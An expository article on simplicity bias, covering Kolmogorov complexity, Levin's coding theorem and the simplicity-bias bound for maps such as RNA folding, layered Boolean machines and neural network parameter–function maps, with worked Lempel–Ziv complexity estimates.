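# Simplicity bias: Kolmogorov complexity as a predictor of common outputs in genotype–phenotype maps and neural networks

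## What does it mean to say that a system favours simple outputs?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a system's most frequent outputs to be simple when its inputs are picked at random. An output is simple if a short description is enough to reproduce it. The more complex an output is, the lower the upper limit on its probability. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) named the effect in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* and derived an approximate formula for this limit. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists protein and RNA shapes, models of financial markets, differential equations and neural networks among the systems in which researchers have since reported the effect. The reasoning behind simplicity bias comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded in the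 1960s. This field measures the information in an object by the length of the computer programs that produce it.

To see the intuition, imagine a monkey typing on a typewriter with M keys, hitting each key with equal chance. Any particular text of 1,000 characters has probability 1/M^1000, whether it is a page of Shakespeare or the digits 01 over and over. Now connect the keyboard to a computer that runs whatever the monkey types as a program. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, point out that the 21 characters `print "01" 500 times;` produce the thousand digits 010101…. The probability of this text is now at least 1/M^21, and it is higher if we count other programs that print the same digits. The computer has made the text at least M^979 times more likely, and for a keyboard of 50 keys that factor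 has more than 1,600 digits.

The shortest program that prints a patternless text of 1,000 characters quotes the whole text, which in this language makes the program nine characters longer than the text. Louis notes in *‘Simplicity bias’ in science* that most sequences are patternless, so the typewriter and the computer are about equally likely to produce any one of them.

### Sequences to shapes, weights to functions

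An input–output map is a fixed rule that turns each input into one output. A plain typewriter is such a map. Each text comes from exactly one series of keystrokes, so random typing is equally likely to produce any text of a given length. A bias can appear only when some outputs come from more inputs than others. The output probability P(x) is the chance that a randomly drawn input produces the output x. If every input is equally likely to be drawn, P(x) is the share of inputs that produce x. For example, if 300 of a map's 1,000 inputs produce x, P(x) is 0.3.

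RNA folding is one such map. RNA is a chain of four kinds of base, and it bends back on itself so that some of its bases bond in pairs. The pattern of bonds is its secondary structure. Biologists call the genetic sequence the genotype and the form or trait it produces the phenotype, so the rule that takes a sequence to its structure is a genotype–phenotype map. Here P(x) is the phenotype frequency, the share of all genotypes that produce phenotype x. In a standard notation, a dot marks an unpaired base and matching brackets mark two bases that bond. The 12-base structure `(((...)))...` is a stem of three pairs that ends in a loop of three bases, followed by three more unpaired bases. For chains of 55 bases, Dingle and colleagues put the number of sequences at about 1.3 × 10^33 and the number of structures at around 10^13. That is an average of some 10^20 sequences per structure, though this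 average does not show how evenly the sequences are spread.

A neural network gives rise to a map of the same kind. The network computes an output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and changing the weights can change the function it computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define the parameter–function map as the rule that assigns to each setting θ of the weights the function f_θ that the network computes with those weights. Their smallest network has about 2,000 weights, takes seven binary digits as input and outputs a single binary digit. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so listing the network's outputs for all of them in a fixed order gives a string of 128 bits that describes the function completely. There are 2^128 such strings, about 3 ×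 10^38.

The input to the parameter–function map is the setting of the network's weights, just as the input to the RNA map is the sequence of bases. The seven digits are the input to the network itself. Sampling the map at random therefore means drawing all the weights from, for instance, a bell curve and checking which function the untrained network computes. The probability P(f) of getting each function f this way is the network's prior over functions.

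### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a chosen universal computer, one that can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Outputs that are not strings must first be translated into strings. For RNA, Dingle and colleagues write 00 for a dot, 10 for an opening bracket and 01 for a closing one, so the 12-base structure above becomes the 24 bits 101010000000010101000000.

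A string's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of computer, but only up to an additive constant. A pattern that takes 21 characters in one programming language may take 40 in another, but the invariance theorem bounds such differences. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c for every string x. This is because U can run any program for V through an interpreter, and the same interpreter works for every x. Putting it in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. An interpreter that lets V run programs for U gives the bound in the other direction.

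The constant does not depend on x, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is small. An interpreter of a few thousand bits is negligible next to a string of complexity one million bits, but far larger than the 24 bits of a small RNA structure. Dingle and colleagues concede that such constants can be proved negligible only in the limit of large complexities, and that many real systems are nowhere near that limit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, go further. One can exchange an encoding that makes a given hypothesis short for another that makes it long, so in their view no encoding-independent fact settles which individual models are simple. This does not contradict the theorem, which constrains an infinite list of strings. The objection applies to any finite list, because one can always build a computer that produces a chosen output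 from a one-bit program. One can still test whether a complexity measure fixed in advance, for reasons unrelated to the map, predicts which outputs are common.

No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. Running all programs in order of length until one prints x doesn't work, because some programs run forever and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which. A proof by contradiction rules out every other method too. Suppose a program of L bits could compute K for any string. Then a second program could go through all strings in order, use the first program to compute the complexity of each, and print the first string whose complexity exceeds L by a million bits. The second program would be longer than the first only by a search loop of perhaps a few thousand bits, yet it would print a string too complex for any program that short to print. This is a contradiction, so the first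 program cannot exist.

Upper limits on K are easy to find, because K(x) is no greater than the length of any program that prints x. In practice, researchers therefore use file compression to obtain a computable estimate, K̃(x).

Simple strings are rare. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 2^(n−c+1) − 1 programs with at most n − c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^(c−1) has a program at least c bits shorter than itself. For example, fewer than one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits, and fewer than one in 500,000 by twenty. This holds for strings of every length and on every computer. A long string picked at random is therefore almost certain to be incompressible, and the number of strings of a given complexity roughly doubles with each extra bit.

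### Three claims that share a phrase

Saying that a system favours simple outputs can mean that a single simple output is more likely than a single complex one, or that all the simple outputs together are more likely than all the complex ones. It can also mean that a network trained on examples ends up with simple solutions. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Simplicity bias, as Dingle and colleagues define it, limits the probability of each individual output under random sampling. Their bound is P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x)−b), where the constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. If a is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the maximum probability of x. The bound implies that a very probable output must be simple and that a very complex output must be improbable. Because it is only an upper limit, it does not imply that every simple output is likelier than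 every complex one. Simple outputs can also be rare, and *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) even treats an abundance of simple but improbable outputs as a signature of simplicity bias. Levin's coding theorem, by contrast, bounds the probability from both above and below, but it applies only to universal computers.

A system can favour simple outputs and still produce a complex one on most random draws. For example, a map might have ten simple outputs, each with probability 1 per cent, and 900,000 complex outputs, each with probability one in a million. Each simple output is ten thousand times likelier than each complex one, yet nine draws in ten give a complex output because there are so many of them. More generally, if the number of outputs with complexity K grows as 2^K and the probability of each falls as 2^(−aK), their total probability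 scales as 2^((1−a)K). When a = 1, all levels of complexity are about equally likely. When a is below 1, complex outputs are more likely as a group, even though each is less likely than a simple one.

This happens in real networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) drew random weights from a bell curve for a network with seven binary inputs, and varied the curve's standard deviation. When it was 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity, as the cancellation predicts. When it was 8, they estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions grew faster with complexity than their individual probabilities fell, so random weights overwhelmingly produced complex functions.

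Random sampling involves no data, goal or search, whereas gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, starts from one setting of the weights and changes it in small steps to reduce the errors on a set of examples. It might end at simple functions because these occupy more of the space of weights, in which case the preference comes from the map. But the preference might also come from the steps themselves. In a two-layer network without nonlinear elements, plain gradient descent from small initial weights learns the patterns in the data one after another, strongest first, so the solution gradually grows more complex. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) contrasts this with spectral gradient descent, which uses a different rule for changing the weights of the same network and learns all the patterns at the same speed, without the gradual build-up. These networks are idealised, and "complex"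 here means a larger number of independent patterns, not a longer program.

The literature uses "simplicity bias" in different senses without distinguishing them. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) applies the term to the tendency of networks to favour simpler hypotheses when more complex ones fit the data equally well. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses it for a preference that exists "even before training". *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that several inequivalent notions of simplicity are also in use. It is clearer to reserve "simplicity bias" for random sampling and to say explicitly when a preference arises during training.

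### The puzzle about neural networks

Researchers train a network on a training set, which contains examples with the right answers, and test it on a separate test set of examples it has not seen. The generalisation error is the share of unseen examples that the trained network gets wrong, estimated from the test set. (Some researchers use the term for the difference between the test and training errors, which is the same number when the network makes no errors in training.) Mingard and colleagues trained the seven-digit network on 64 of the 128 possible questions and tested it on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, that answer every training question correctly, and they differ on the rest. A learner that picked one of them uniformly at random would, on average, get half the test questions right. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one function over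 others that fit the training data equally well.

Large networks plainly have a useful bias, but it is hard to say why. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They did not use weight decay or data augmentation, two standard ways to reduce overfitting. The network classified every training image correctly, and 85.75 per cent of the test images. When they trained the same network on random labels, it still fitted every training image but scored 9.78 per cent on the test images, no better than chance. The network is therefore flexible enough to memorise noise, yet with real labels it learns a rule that works on new images. Classical learning theory guarantees good prediction when the learner chooses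 from a limited class of functions, but a class that can fit arbitrary labels is not limited in any useful way. Valle Pérez and colleagues proposed that the explanation is the parameter–function map, whose bias towards simple functions would suit the structured data of the real world. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual function to good prediction. They argue that any such account therefore has to assume that simple functions are the right ones for the data, and must justify that assumption.

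## Why should simple outputs be more probable?

The example of the monkey at the computer shows why a text with a short program turns up often. Leonid Levin's coding theorem of 1974 proves the converse for universal computers. A text that turns up often must have a short program, so it can't be common only because an enormous number of long programs print it. RNA folding and neural networks are not universal computers, and only a weaker result holds for maps like these.

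### Levin's coding theorem

The theorem concerns a prefix machine, a universal computer that reads its program one bit at a time and determines from those bits alone where the program ends, so no complete program is the beginning of another. A random program can be defined by tossing a coin for each bit the machine reads, which gives each particular program of l bits probability 2^(−l). These probabilities add up to at most 1, because no series of tosses can produce two different programs. Programs that mark their own end are slightly longer than others. For a string of n bits, Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, bounds K(x) on such a machine by n + 2 log2 n plus a constant, so a patternless string of 1,000 bits needs at most about 20 extra bits, apart from the constant.

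If P(x) is the probability that the machine prints x, the coding theorem is

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+O(1)).

The O(1) term is a number of bits that depends on the machine but not on x. The lower bound on P(x) holds because the shortest program for x has K(x) bits, so the coin tosses produce it with probability 2^(−K(x)), and every other program that prints x adds to P(x).

The upper bound is harder to prove because the other programs that print x might add a lot to its probability. Suppose that 2^900 different programs of 1,000 bits each print x. Their combined probability is 2^900 × 2^(−1,000) = 2^(−100). The theorem then implies that x also has a program of about 100 bits, although nothing in the long programs shows what that program is.

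One can construct the short program by giving probable outputs short codewords. The interval from 0 to 1 can be divided into segments, one for each output, each as wide as that output's probability. A string of bits also marks out a segment. For instance, 101 stands for all numbers whose binary expansion starts with 0.101, a segment of width 1/8. Any segment of width P(x) contains one of these binary segments that is at least a quarter as wide, so a codeword of at most −log2 P(x) + 2 bits is enough to pick out x. The codeword and a fixed decoding routine together form a program for x.

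No algorithm can compute P(x), so the segment widths are never final. One can run all programs side by side and keep a running total of the probabilities of those that have printed x, but another program may always print x later. The proof in Gács's notes therefore assigns segments while the programs run. Whenever the running total for x passes another power of one half (1/1,024, then 1/512, then 1/256), x receives a new segment half as wide as that power. The widths for a single x form a geometric series that adds up to no more than P(x), so all the segments fit on the line. The widest segment for x is at least P(x)/4 wide, which adds only two more bits to the codeword. To decode a codeword, a program repeats this process until the segment containing that codeword appears. K(x) is therefore at most −log2 P(x) + 4 plus the length of the decoding routine, which is the upper half of the theorem.

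All the programs that print x are thus together only a constant factor more likely than the shortest one alone. But a similar equality fails for monotone machines, which write their output bit by bit and may run forever. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* recounts that Levin conjectured this equality and Gács disproved it, though a slightly weaker bound holds.

### The weaker result for ordinary maps

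For most maps in science, an algorithm can compute the output for every input in finite time. Dingle and colleagues call such maps computable and derive a bound for them using a standard argument from algorithmic information theory. Let f be the map and let n specify the set of inputs, for example by giving the length of the sequences.

The argument starts with a complete table of outputs and their probabilities, made by applying the map f to every input and counting how often each output occurs. Shannon–Fano–Elias coding then assigns each output x a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with length equal to its probability P(x). Suppose four of a map's eight inputs produce A, two produce B, one produces C and one produces D. A takes up the line from 0 to 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.75, C from 0.75 to 0.875, and D the rest. The codeword for each output is the midpoint of its segment in binary, cut off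 after 1 − log2 P(x) digits (rounded up). This gives 01 for A, 101 for B, 1101 for C and 1111 for D. More probable outputs have shorter codewords, and no codeword is the beginning of another.

A computer that already has f and n can rebuild this table and look up any codeword. The instructions for doing so are the same for every output, so they cost a constant number of bits. Write K(x|f,n) for the length of the shortest program that prints x when the computer has f and n at hand. Then K(x|f,n) ≤ −log2 P(x) + O(1), or, rearranged,

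P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n)+O(1)).

For RNA of 55 bases, building the table would mean folding every possible sequence, which no real computer could do. This doesn't affect the proof, because Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length, not its running time. Because f always finishes, the table contains the exact probabilities, so the proof doesn't need Levin's indirect construction. The inequality is a case of a general rule that *Algorithmic Information Theory* states for any computable probability distribution P: K(x) ≤ −log P(x) + K(P), up to a constant.

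This result holds for every computable map, including maps with no bias. For the plain typewriter, the inequality means only that describing a text never takes many more bits than writing it out. The inequality alone therefore does not imply that common outputs will look simple to someone who knows nothing about the map.

### From a theorem to a prediction

Dingle and colleagues get such a prediction by replacing K(x|f,n) with a quantity they can calculate from x alone. This requires two assumptions, which contain the empirical content of simplicity bias.

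The first assumption is that K(x|f,n) is close to K(x). It cannot be much larger, since a program may ignore the extra information about f and n. It can be smaller, but only by the number of bits that it takes to describe the map and its size:

K(x) ≤ K(x|f,n) + K(f) + K(n) + O(1).

If the map follows a fixed set of rules while its outputs become longer and more complex, K(f) stays the same and K(n) grows very slowly, so the difference is negligible for large outputs. RNA folding follows the same physical rules for chains of any length, so it meets this condition in the limit. It does not strictly meet the condition at 55 bases, because about 43 bits are enough to number the roughly 10^13 structures, while any program containing the folding rules and bond energies is far longer. The proof therefore doesn't cover the RNA map at the size Dingle and colleagues tested. They conjecture that their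 asymptotic result is still approximately true well outside the range where they can prove it.

The second assumption is that the estimate K̃(x) rises and falls with K(x). Together the two assumptions give the simplicity-bias bound, P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x)−b), where the constants a and b account for the unknown O(1) terms and the quirks of the estimate. Dingle and colleagues call this formula an ansatz, an informed guess at the form of the answer, to be checked against data.

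They list five conditions under which they expect the bound to work. Two of these correspond to the assumptions just described, that the map must have limited complexity and must produce few pseudorandom outputs. The digits of π are the standard example of a pseudorandom string. A short program can print them, but a compression routine finds no pattern in them and overestimates their complexity. A map that often produced such strings would break the bound, because outputs with a high K̃ would be common. How researchers write down an output can have the same effect. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* gives the extreme case of encrypting every output with a pseudorandom number. The probabilities would not change, but most compression programs would fail to compress even the simplest output.

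The other three conditions ensure that there can be a bias for the bound to describe. There must be many more inputs than outputs, because otherwise the probabilities can't differ much. There must also be many outputs, because the formula describes a trend, which a handful of points can't show. Finally, the map must be nonlinear. For example, a linear map on strings of bits added modulo 2 has no bias. If one input produces x, adding to it each input that the map sends to zero gives all the inputs that produce x. Every output that occurs therefore comes from the same number of inputs.

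These conditions indicate where the bias is likely but do not prove that it will appear. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* notes that researchers still do not fully understand which systems show simplicity bias.

### The slope and the offset

The constant a determines how steeply the limit on P(x) falls as complexity rises. If N_O is the number of outputs and max K̃ is the largest estimated complexity among them, Dingle and colleagues estimate the slope as

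a ≈ log2(N_O) / max K̃.

The formula for a follows from the expectation that, for the most complex outputs, the limit falls to about 1/N_O, the average probability of an output. With b = 0, we get the formula by setting 2^(−a max K̃) equal to 1/N_O and solving for a. If we know the slope from data, we can use the formula in reverse to estimate how many outputs a map has.

One example is a model of a price that fluctuates around a mean. Its output is a 40-bit string that records whether the price is above or below a threshold at each step. All 2^40 strings are possible, so log2(N_O) is 40. The slope is 0.60, which implies a maximum estimated complexity of about 67 bits. No 40-bit string needs that many bits to describe when its length is known, so the estimate, based on Lempel–Ziv compression, is too high for short strings, and the lower slope compensates for this. A slope below 1 may therefore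 be due to the complexity estimate as much as to the map.

The constant b moves the whole limit up or down. Its default value is 0, and a small sample of outputs is usually enough to improve on this. For RNA of 55 bases, Dingle and colleagues found the most common level of complexity in their sample, took the most probable structure at that level, and chose b so that the limit equalled that structure's probability. The result, b = 3.2, puts the limit about nine times lower than the default does. The slope for the same map was 0.32, so each extra bit of estimated complexity lowers the limit by about 20 per cent, and ten extra bits lower it ninefold. Guessing which of two outputs is more probable requires only their complexities, so neither constant is needed.

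### Why there is no lower limit

The coding theorem's lower bound holds for a universal computer because the shortest program for x is itself an input that produces x. An ordinary map cannot run programs, so this argument does not apply to it. For example, the RNA structure `(((...)))...` has a short description, but RNA folding cannot take that description as input and produce the structure. Whether many sequences fold into it depends on the chemistry.

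A simple output can be extremely rare. For example, suppose a rule turns every string of 100 bits into 100 zeros, except for the string of 100 ones, which it turns into 0101…01. The rule takes one sentence to state and 0101…01 is very simple, but that output has probability 2^(−100).

Even so, a random input is unlikely to produce an output far below the limit. The outputs for which P(x) is less than 2^(−K(x|f,n))/1,024 have a total probability of less than 1/1,024 of the sum of 2^(−K(x|f,n)) over all outputs. That sum is at most 1 because the shortest programs for different outputs are prefix programs, so fewer than one random input in 1,024 produces such an output. Gács proves the same result for probability distributions in general, with any factor 2^k in place of 1,024.

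Dingle and colleagues expect the bound to be close for most inputs but loose for many outputs, because a few outputs can account for a large share of the inputs. In the RNA map, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the structures account for half of all sequences, so the other structures have on average only about half the mean probability. The proof above concerns the true complexity given the map, so how close real outputs come to a line based on K̃ has to be measured.

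### A biased map that does not favour simplicity

To test the condition of limited complexity, Dingle and colleagues built a map whose own complexity they could control. The map takes a string of n bits and applies an n × n matrix whose entries are 1 or −1. Each row of the matrix gives one sum, adding the input bits where the row has a 1 and subtracting them where it has a −1. The corresponding output bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. The map is nonlinear because of this threshold and resembles a layer of a simple neural network.

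They first filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries and tried a billion of the roughly four billion inputs. The map was strongly biased, with fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs accounting for more than half of the inputs, but an output's probability did not correlate with its complexity. Which outputs are common depends on the accidental details of the matrix, which takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 bits to describe, while an output has only 32. This imbalance gets worse as n grows. The inequality for computable maps still holds, because the common outputs have short descriptions for a computer that already has the matrix, even though they look like any other string without it.

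Dingle and colleagues then used circulant matrices, in which each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The first row determines the whole matrix, so a simple first row makes a simple map. For 25,000 matrices of size 20 × 20, they divided the mean complexity of all outputs by the mean complexity of the outputs that random inputs produce. The ratio was well above 1, which indicates simplicity bias, only when the first row was very simple. A circulant matrix is defined by 20 bits, compared with 400 for an arbitrary matrix, but this reduction alone did not restore the bias. This fits the theory, which requires the map to be much simpler than its outputs. An irregular 20-bit row is about as complex as a 20-bit output.

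The experiment supports the condition but not the formula for the slope. Dingle and colleagues examined a simple 32 × 32 circulant matrix in detail, and the formula worked poorly for it, so they fitted the slope to the data instead. They suspect this happened because a large share of inputs produce only zeros. They also had no theory of how simple a map has to be before the bias appears.

### How depth creates a bias

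The coding argument applies equally to maps with a strong bias and to maps with none, so it doesn't establish how large a given map's bias is or what produces it. *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) answers both questions for one family of maps by calculating the probabilities directly.

His machines have k true-or-false inputs and several layers of k nodes, with a single node at the top that gives the result. Each node applies a Boolean function, which is a rule that turns the k true-or-false values from the layer below into one. The whole machine therefore computes a Boolean function of its k inputs, which can be written as a truth table of 2^k bits. To sample the map, one draws the rule for each node uniformly at random and records the function that the machine computes.

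A machine with two inputs and one layer below the top node has three nodes. Each node can follow any of 16 rules, so there are 4,096 possible machines. They compute only 16 functions, so without bias each function would come from 256 machines. Fink's formula gives 680 machines each for "always true" and "always false". Each of the eight functions with one or three 1s in its truth table, such as "and" and "or", comes from 216 machines. Each of the remaining six functions, which have two 1s, comes from 168.

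Building the machine from the top layer down shows why. Suppose the part built so far has a truth table with w ones among its 2^k entries. A new layer of random rules underneath sends each setting of the inputs to a random entry of that table, so each entry of the new table is independently 1 with probability w/2^k. The new number of ones will be near w but rarely equal to it, and it drifts again with each further layer. If it reaches zero or 2^k, it can never change, because the function has become constant. Population geneticists use the same calculation to model how a gene variant drifts until it dies out or takes over.

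This drift creates the bias by spreading the machines more and more evenly over the possible numbers of ones. With seven inputs, only 128 functions have a single 1 in their truth table, but about 2.4 × 10^37 functions have 64. When both groups are about equally likely, each function in the small group is about 10^35 times as probable as each function in the large one.

Meanwhile, more and more machines compute a constant function. With two inputs and ten layers below the top node, 95 per cent of machines do. Fink shows that the spreading happens about twice as fast as the collapse into constants, so there is a range of depths at which the bias among the other functions is strong. Fink's follow-up paper, *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (2026), puts the peak of the bias at a depth proportional to 2^k, which is on the order of a hundred layers for seven inputs and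 a million for twenty.

Near this depth, the probability of a function approaches 2^(−I), where I is the number of bits needed to state how many ones its truth table contains and then identify the table among all those with that number of ones. This has the same form as the simplicity-bias bound with a slope of 1, but it gives the probability itself rather than an upper limit. It also shows how the bias depends on depth, which the coding argument does not. The inequality for computable maps also holds for a single node with no layers beneath it, where all functions are equally likely.

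The quantity I is not Kolmogorov complexity, however. A function that copies the first of seven inputs has a very short description, but half of its truth table consists of ones, so I is about 131 bits. These machines produce it exactly as rarely as a patternless table with 64 ones. On his institute's website, Fink summarises the result as a proof that depth drives the outputs "towards algorithmic probability", the distribution that a universal computer produces from random programs. That claim is too strong, since a universal computer would produce the copying function far more often than a patternless one. The calculation does establish a preference for truth tables with very few or very many ones, which are all fairly simple but are not the only simple tables.

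Fink conjectures that repeatedly applying irreversible local rules, whose inputs can't be recovered from their outputs, generally leads to a bias towards simplicity. He also reports seeing this bias in machines that branch like a tree, where no two paths lead to the same node. But irreversible rules do not always have this effect. *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (2020) analyses random layered machines whose nodes share a particular type of rule. Rules that output one value more often than the other, such as "and" and "or", restrict deep machines to a smaller set of typical functions. The majority rule, which outputs whichever value most of its inputs have, is just as irreversible but treats true and false alike. With suitable starting conditions, machines built from it approach a uniform distribution over all Boolean functions as their depth increases, which leaves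 no bias towards simple functions.

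## How is complexity estimated when it cannot be computed?

To use the simplicity-bias bound, researchers need a number K̃(x) that they can calculate from the output alone. Most work on simplicity bias uses a measure that Dingle and colleagues adapted from one published by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv in 1976. It is based on the idea that a string with a pattern repeats itself, so most of it can be described briefly as copies of earlier parts.

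### Counting words

The 1976 procedure reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words. As Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond Typical Strings*, each new word is the longest run of upcoming symbols that has already occurred, extended by the next symbol. The earlier occurrence must start before the new word but may overlap it. If the string ends before the run can be extended, the remainder counts as a word. The total number of words is N_w.

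A word can be described by pointing back to the place it copies from, and it takes log2(n) bits to pick one of n places. The number of words times log2(n) therefore approximates the length of a description of the string. The adapted measure takes the average over both reading directions:

C_LZ(x) = log2(n) × [N_w(x) + N_w(x reversed)] / 2.

Averaging allows half-integer word counts, which gives a finer scale. It also suits objects with no natural direction. Strings of only 0s or only 1s get the value log2(n) instead, because stating n is enough to describe them, whereas the parsing rule counts two words.

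For strings of 16 bits, log2(n) is 4. Three examples show the range:

| String | Words, read forwards | Words, read backwards | C_LZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `0000000000000000` | `0`, `000000000000000` | the same | 4 (special case) |
| `0101010101010101` | `0`, `1`, `01010101010101` | `1`, `0`, `10101010101010` | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| `0001101001000101` | `0`, `001`, `10`, `100`, `1000`, `101` | `1`, `0`, `100`, `01001`, `011`, `000` | 4 × 6 = 24 |

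The first word in the third string is `0`. The next two zeros repeat the first one, and the 1 after them is new, so the second word is `001`. The next symbol, 1, has occurred before, but `10` has not, so `10` is the third word. The last three symbols, `101`, occur earlier in the string, so they form an unfinished sixth word.

The value of 24 is too high, since writing the string out takes only 16 bits. The six words are on average less than three bits long, but the formula counts four bits for each. In long random strings the words grow to about log2(n) bits and the excess disappears. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives the general limit. For a long string from a steady random source, C_LZ divided by n approaches the source's entropy per symbol, which is 1 for fair coin tosses. C_LZ also differs from the size of an actual compressed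 file, because a complete code would have to record how many symbols to copy and which symbol comes next.

The slope a compensates for such overestimates, since doubling every estimate halves a and leaves the bound unchanged. Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, rescale the complexities instead:

K̃(x) = log2(M) × (C_LZ(x) − min C_LZ) / (max C_LZ − min C_LZ),

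where M is the number of possible outputs. The simplest output then has complexity 0, the most complex has log2(M), and the slope is 1.

Rescaling doesn't make the measure finer. The 65,536 strings of 16 bits have only about a dozen different values of C_LZ, so many pairs of short outputs have the same estimated complexity.

### Shapes, curves and functions as strings

The RNA structure `(((...)))...`, encoded with two bits per dot or bracket, is the string `101010000000010101000000`. It has five words when read forwards (`1`, `0`, `10100`, `0000001`, `0101000000`) and four when read backwards, so its C_LZ is 4.5 × log2(24), or about 20.6 bits. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) notes that the measure also works on larger alphabets, so one could instead parse the twelve dots and brackets directly. That gives five words in each direction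 and a C_LZ of 5 × log2(12), or about 17.9 bits. Either encoding is acceptable as long as every structure in the comparison uses the same one.

Converting a curve to a string discards information. The up–down method checks the slope at regular intervals and records 1 if the curve is level or rising and 0 if it is falling. Dingle and colleagues used this method to convert the output of a circadian clock model into 50-bit strings. Two curves that rise and fall at the same times get the same string, even if one is a hundred times higher, so they count as a single output. The encoding therefore affects P(x) as well as K̃(x).

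Another method writes 1 when a value is above a threshold and 0 when it is below. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* applies it with a threshold of 0.5 to the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x with μx(1 − x). For μ between 3.0 and about 3.3, the sequence eventually alternates between two values, both above 0.5. The threshold method then writes only 1s, whereas the up–down method would write 0101…. Over 16 steps, the complexity is 4 with the threshold method and 12 with the up–down method.

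The string for a Boolean function lists its outputs for every combination of inputs, in binary order. For "exactly one of two inputs is 1", the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 give the string 0110. The function that copies the first of seven inputs gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. This string has three words in each direction, so its C_LZ is 3 × 7 = 21.

Shuffling the 128 inputs before listing the outputs would almost certainly make the copying function look patternless, with a complexity estimate near the top of the scale. Mingard points out that the string describes the function only together with the rule for ordering the inputs, so the complexity of that rule must also be counted. Specifying a random order of 128 inputs takes about 716 bits, far more than the 128 bits in each output string. An order can also hide complexity, because listing all the inputs that give 0 first would turn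 every function with 64 ones into the same simple string. A simple ordering, fixed before anyone looks at the outputs, avoids both problems.

### Entropy and prediction

Shannon entropy is a simpler alternative. If a share p of the bits in a string are 1s, the entropy is −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits per symbol. The alternating string has equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so its entropy is 1, the maximum, even though its pattern is obvious. Block entropy captures such patterns better because it uses the frequencies of blocks of k symbols. With k = 2, the alternating string contains only the blocks `01` and `10`, and its estimated description length falls from 16 bits to about 8.

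Longer blocks can reveal longer patterns, but they require much more data. According to Erturk and colleagues, a string must have at least 2^k + k − 1 bits to contain every possible block of length k, which is 1,033 bits for k = 10. In shorter strings many blocks can't appear, so the estimate is usually too low.

Such measures are hard to compare fairly because nearly all random strings are complex, but the differences that matter concern simple ones. Erturk and colleagues therefore used a chain of random walks, each confined to strings below a certain complexity, to reach strings too rare for ordinary sampling. For each measure, they collected 100,000 strings of 200 bits, sampling every level of complexity equally often, and then scored these strings with the other measures.

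The 1976 Lempel–Ziv measure agreed closely with context tree weighting, which predicts each bit from the bits before it and adds up penalties for its errors. It agreed less well with Lempel and Ziv's own 1978 method, which builds each new word by adding one bit to an earlier word. The 1978 method is also very sensitive to small changes in a string. When all levels of complexity had equal weight, flipping one bit changed its estimate by 36 bits on average, compared with 7.8 bits for the 1976 measure (roughly the amount one word adds to the estimate) and 4.1 for context tree weighting. The two Lempel–Ziv measures would have looked equally stable if the test had used ordinary random strings, with an average change of 3 bits each.

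Other measures apply to only one kind of object. Examples are the number of steps it takes to assemble a protein complex and the length of the shortest logical formula for a Boolean function. Their values have a direct meaning for that object, but one can't use them to compare different kinds of map.

### Short strings and small Turing machines

For short strings, the additive constant in the invariance theorem can be larger than the complexity itself. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, add that short strings are hard to compress in practice and that the theory gives no satisfactory answer even for the complexity of a single bit. Their alternative, the coding theorem method, is to measure how often simple computers print a string and use Levin's theorem to infer its complexity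 from that frequency.

The computers are Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape one cell at a time, following a table of rules that depends on the machine's internal state. With five states and two symbols there are 22^10 such tables, or about 26.6 trillion. The researchers used symmetries between machines to reduce the number they had to consider to about 9.7 trillion. They started each machine on a blank tape, stopped it if it had not halted after 500 steps, and recorded what the halting machines wrote. If one in 1,024 of the halting machines prints a string, the string's estimated complexity is −log2(1/1,024) = 10 bits. They obtained values for every string up to 11 bits long and most strings 12 to 16 bits long.

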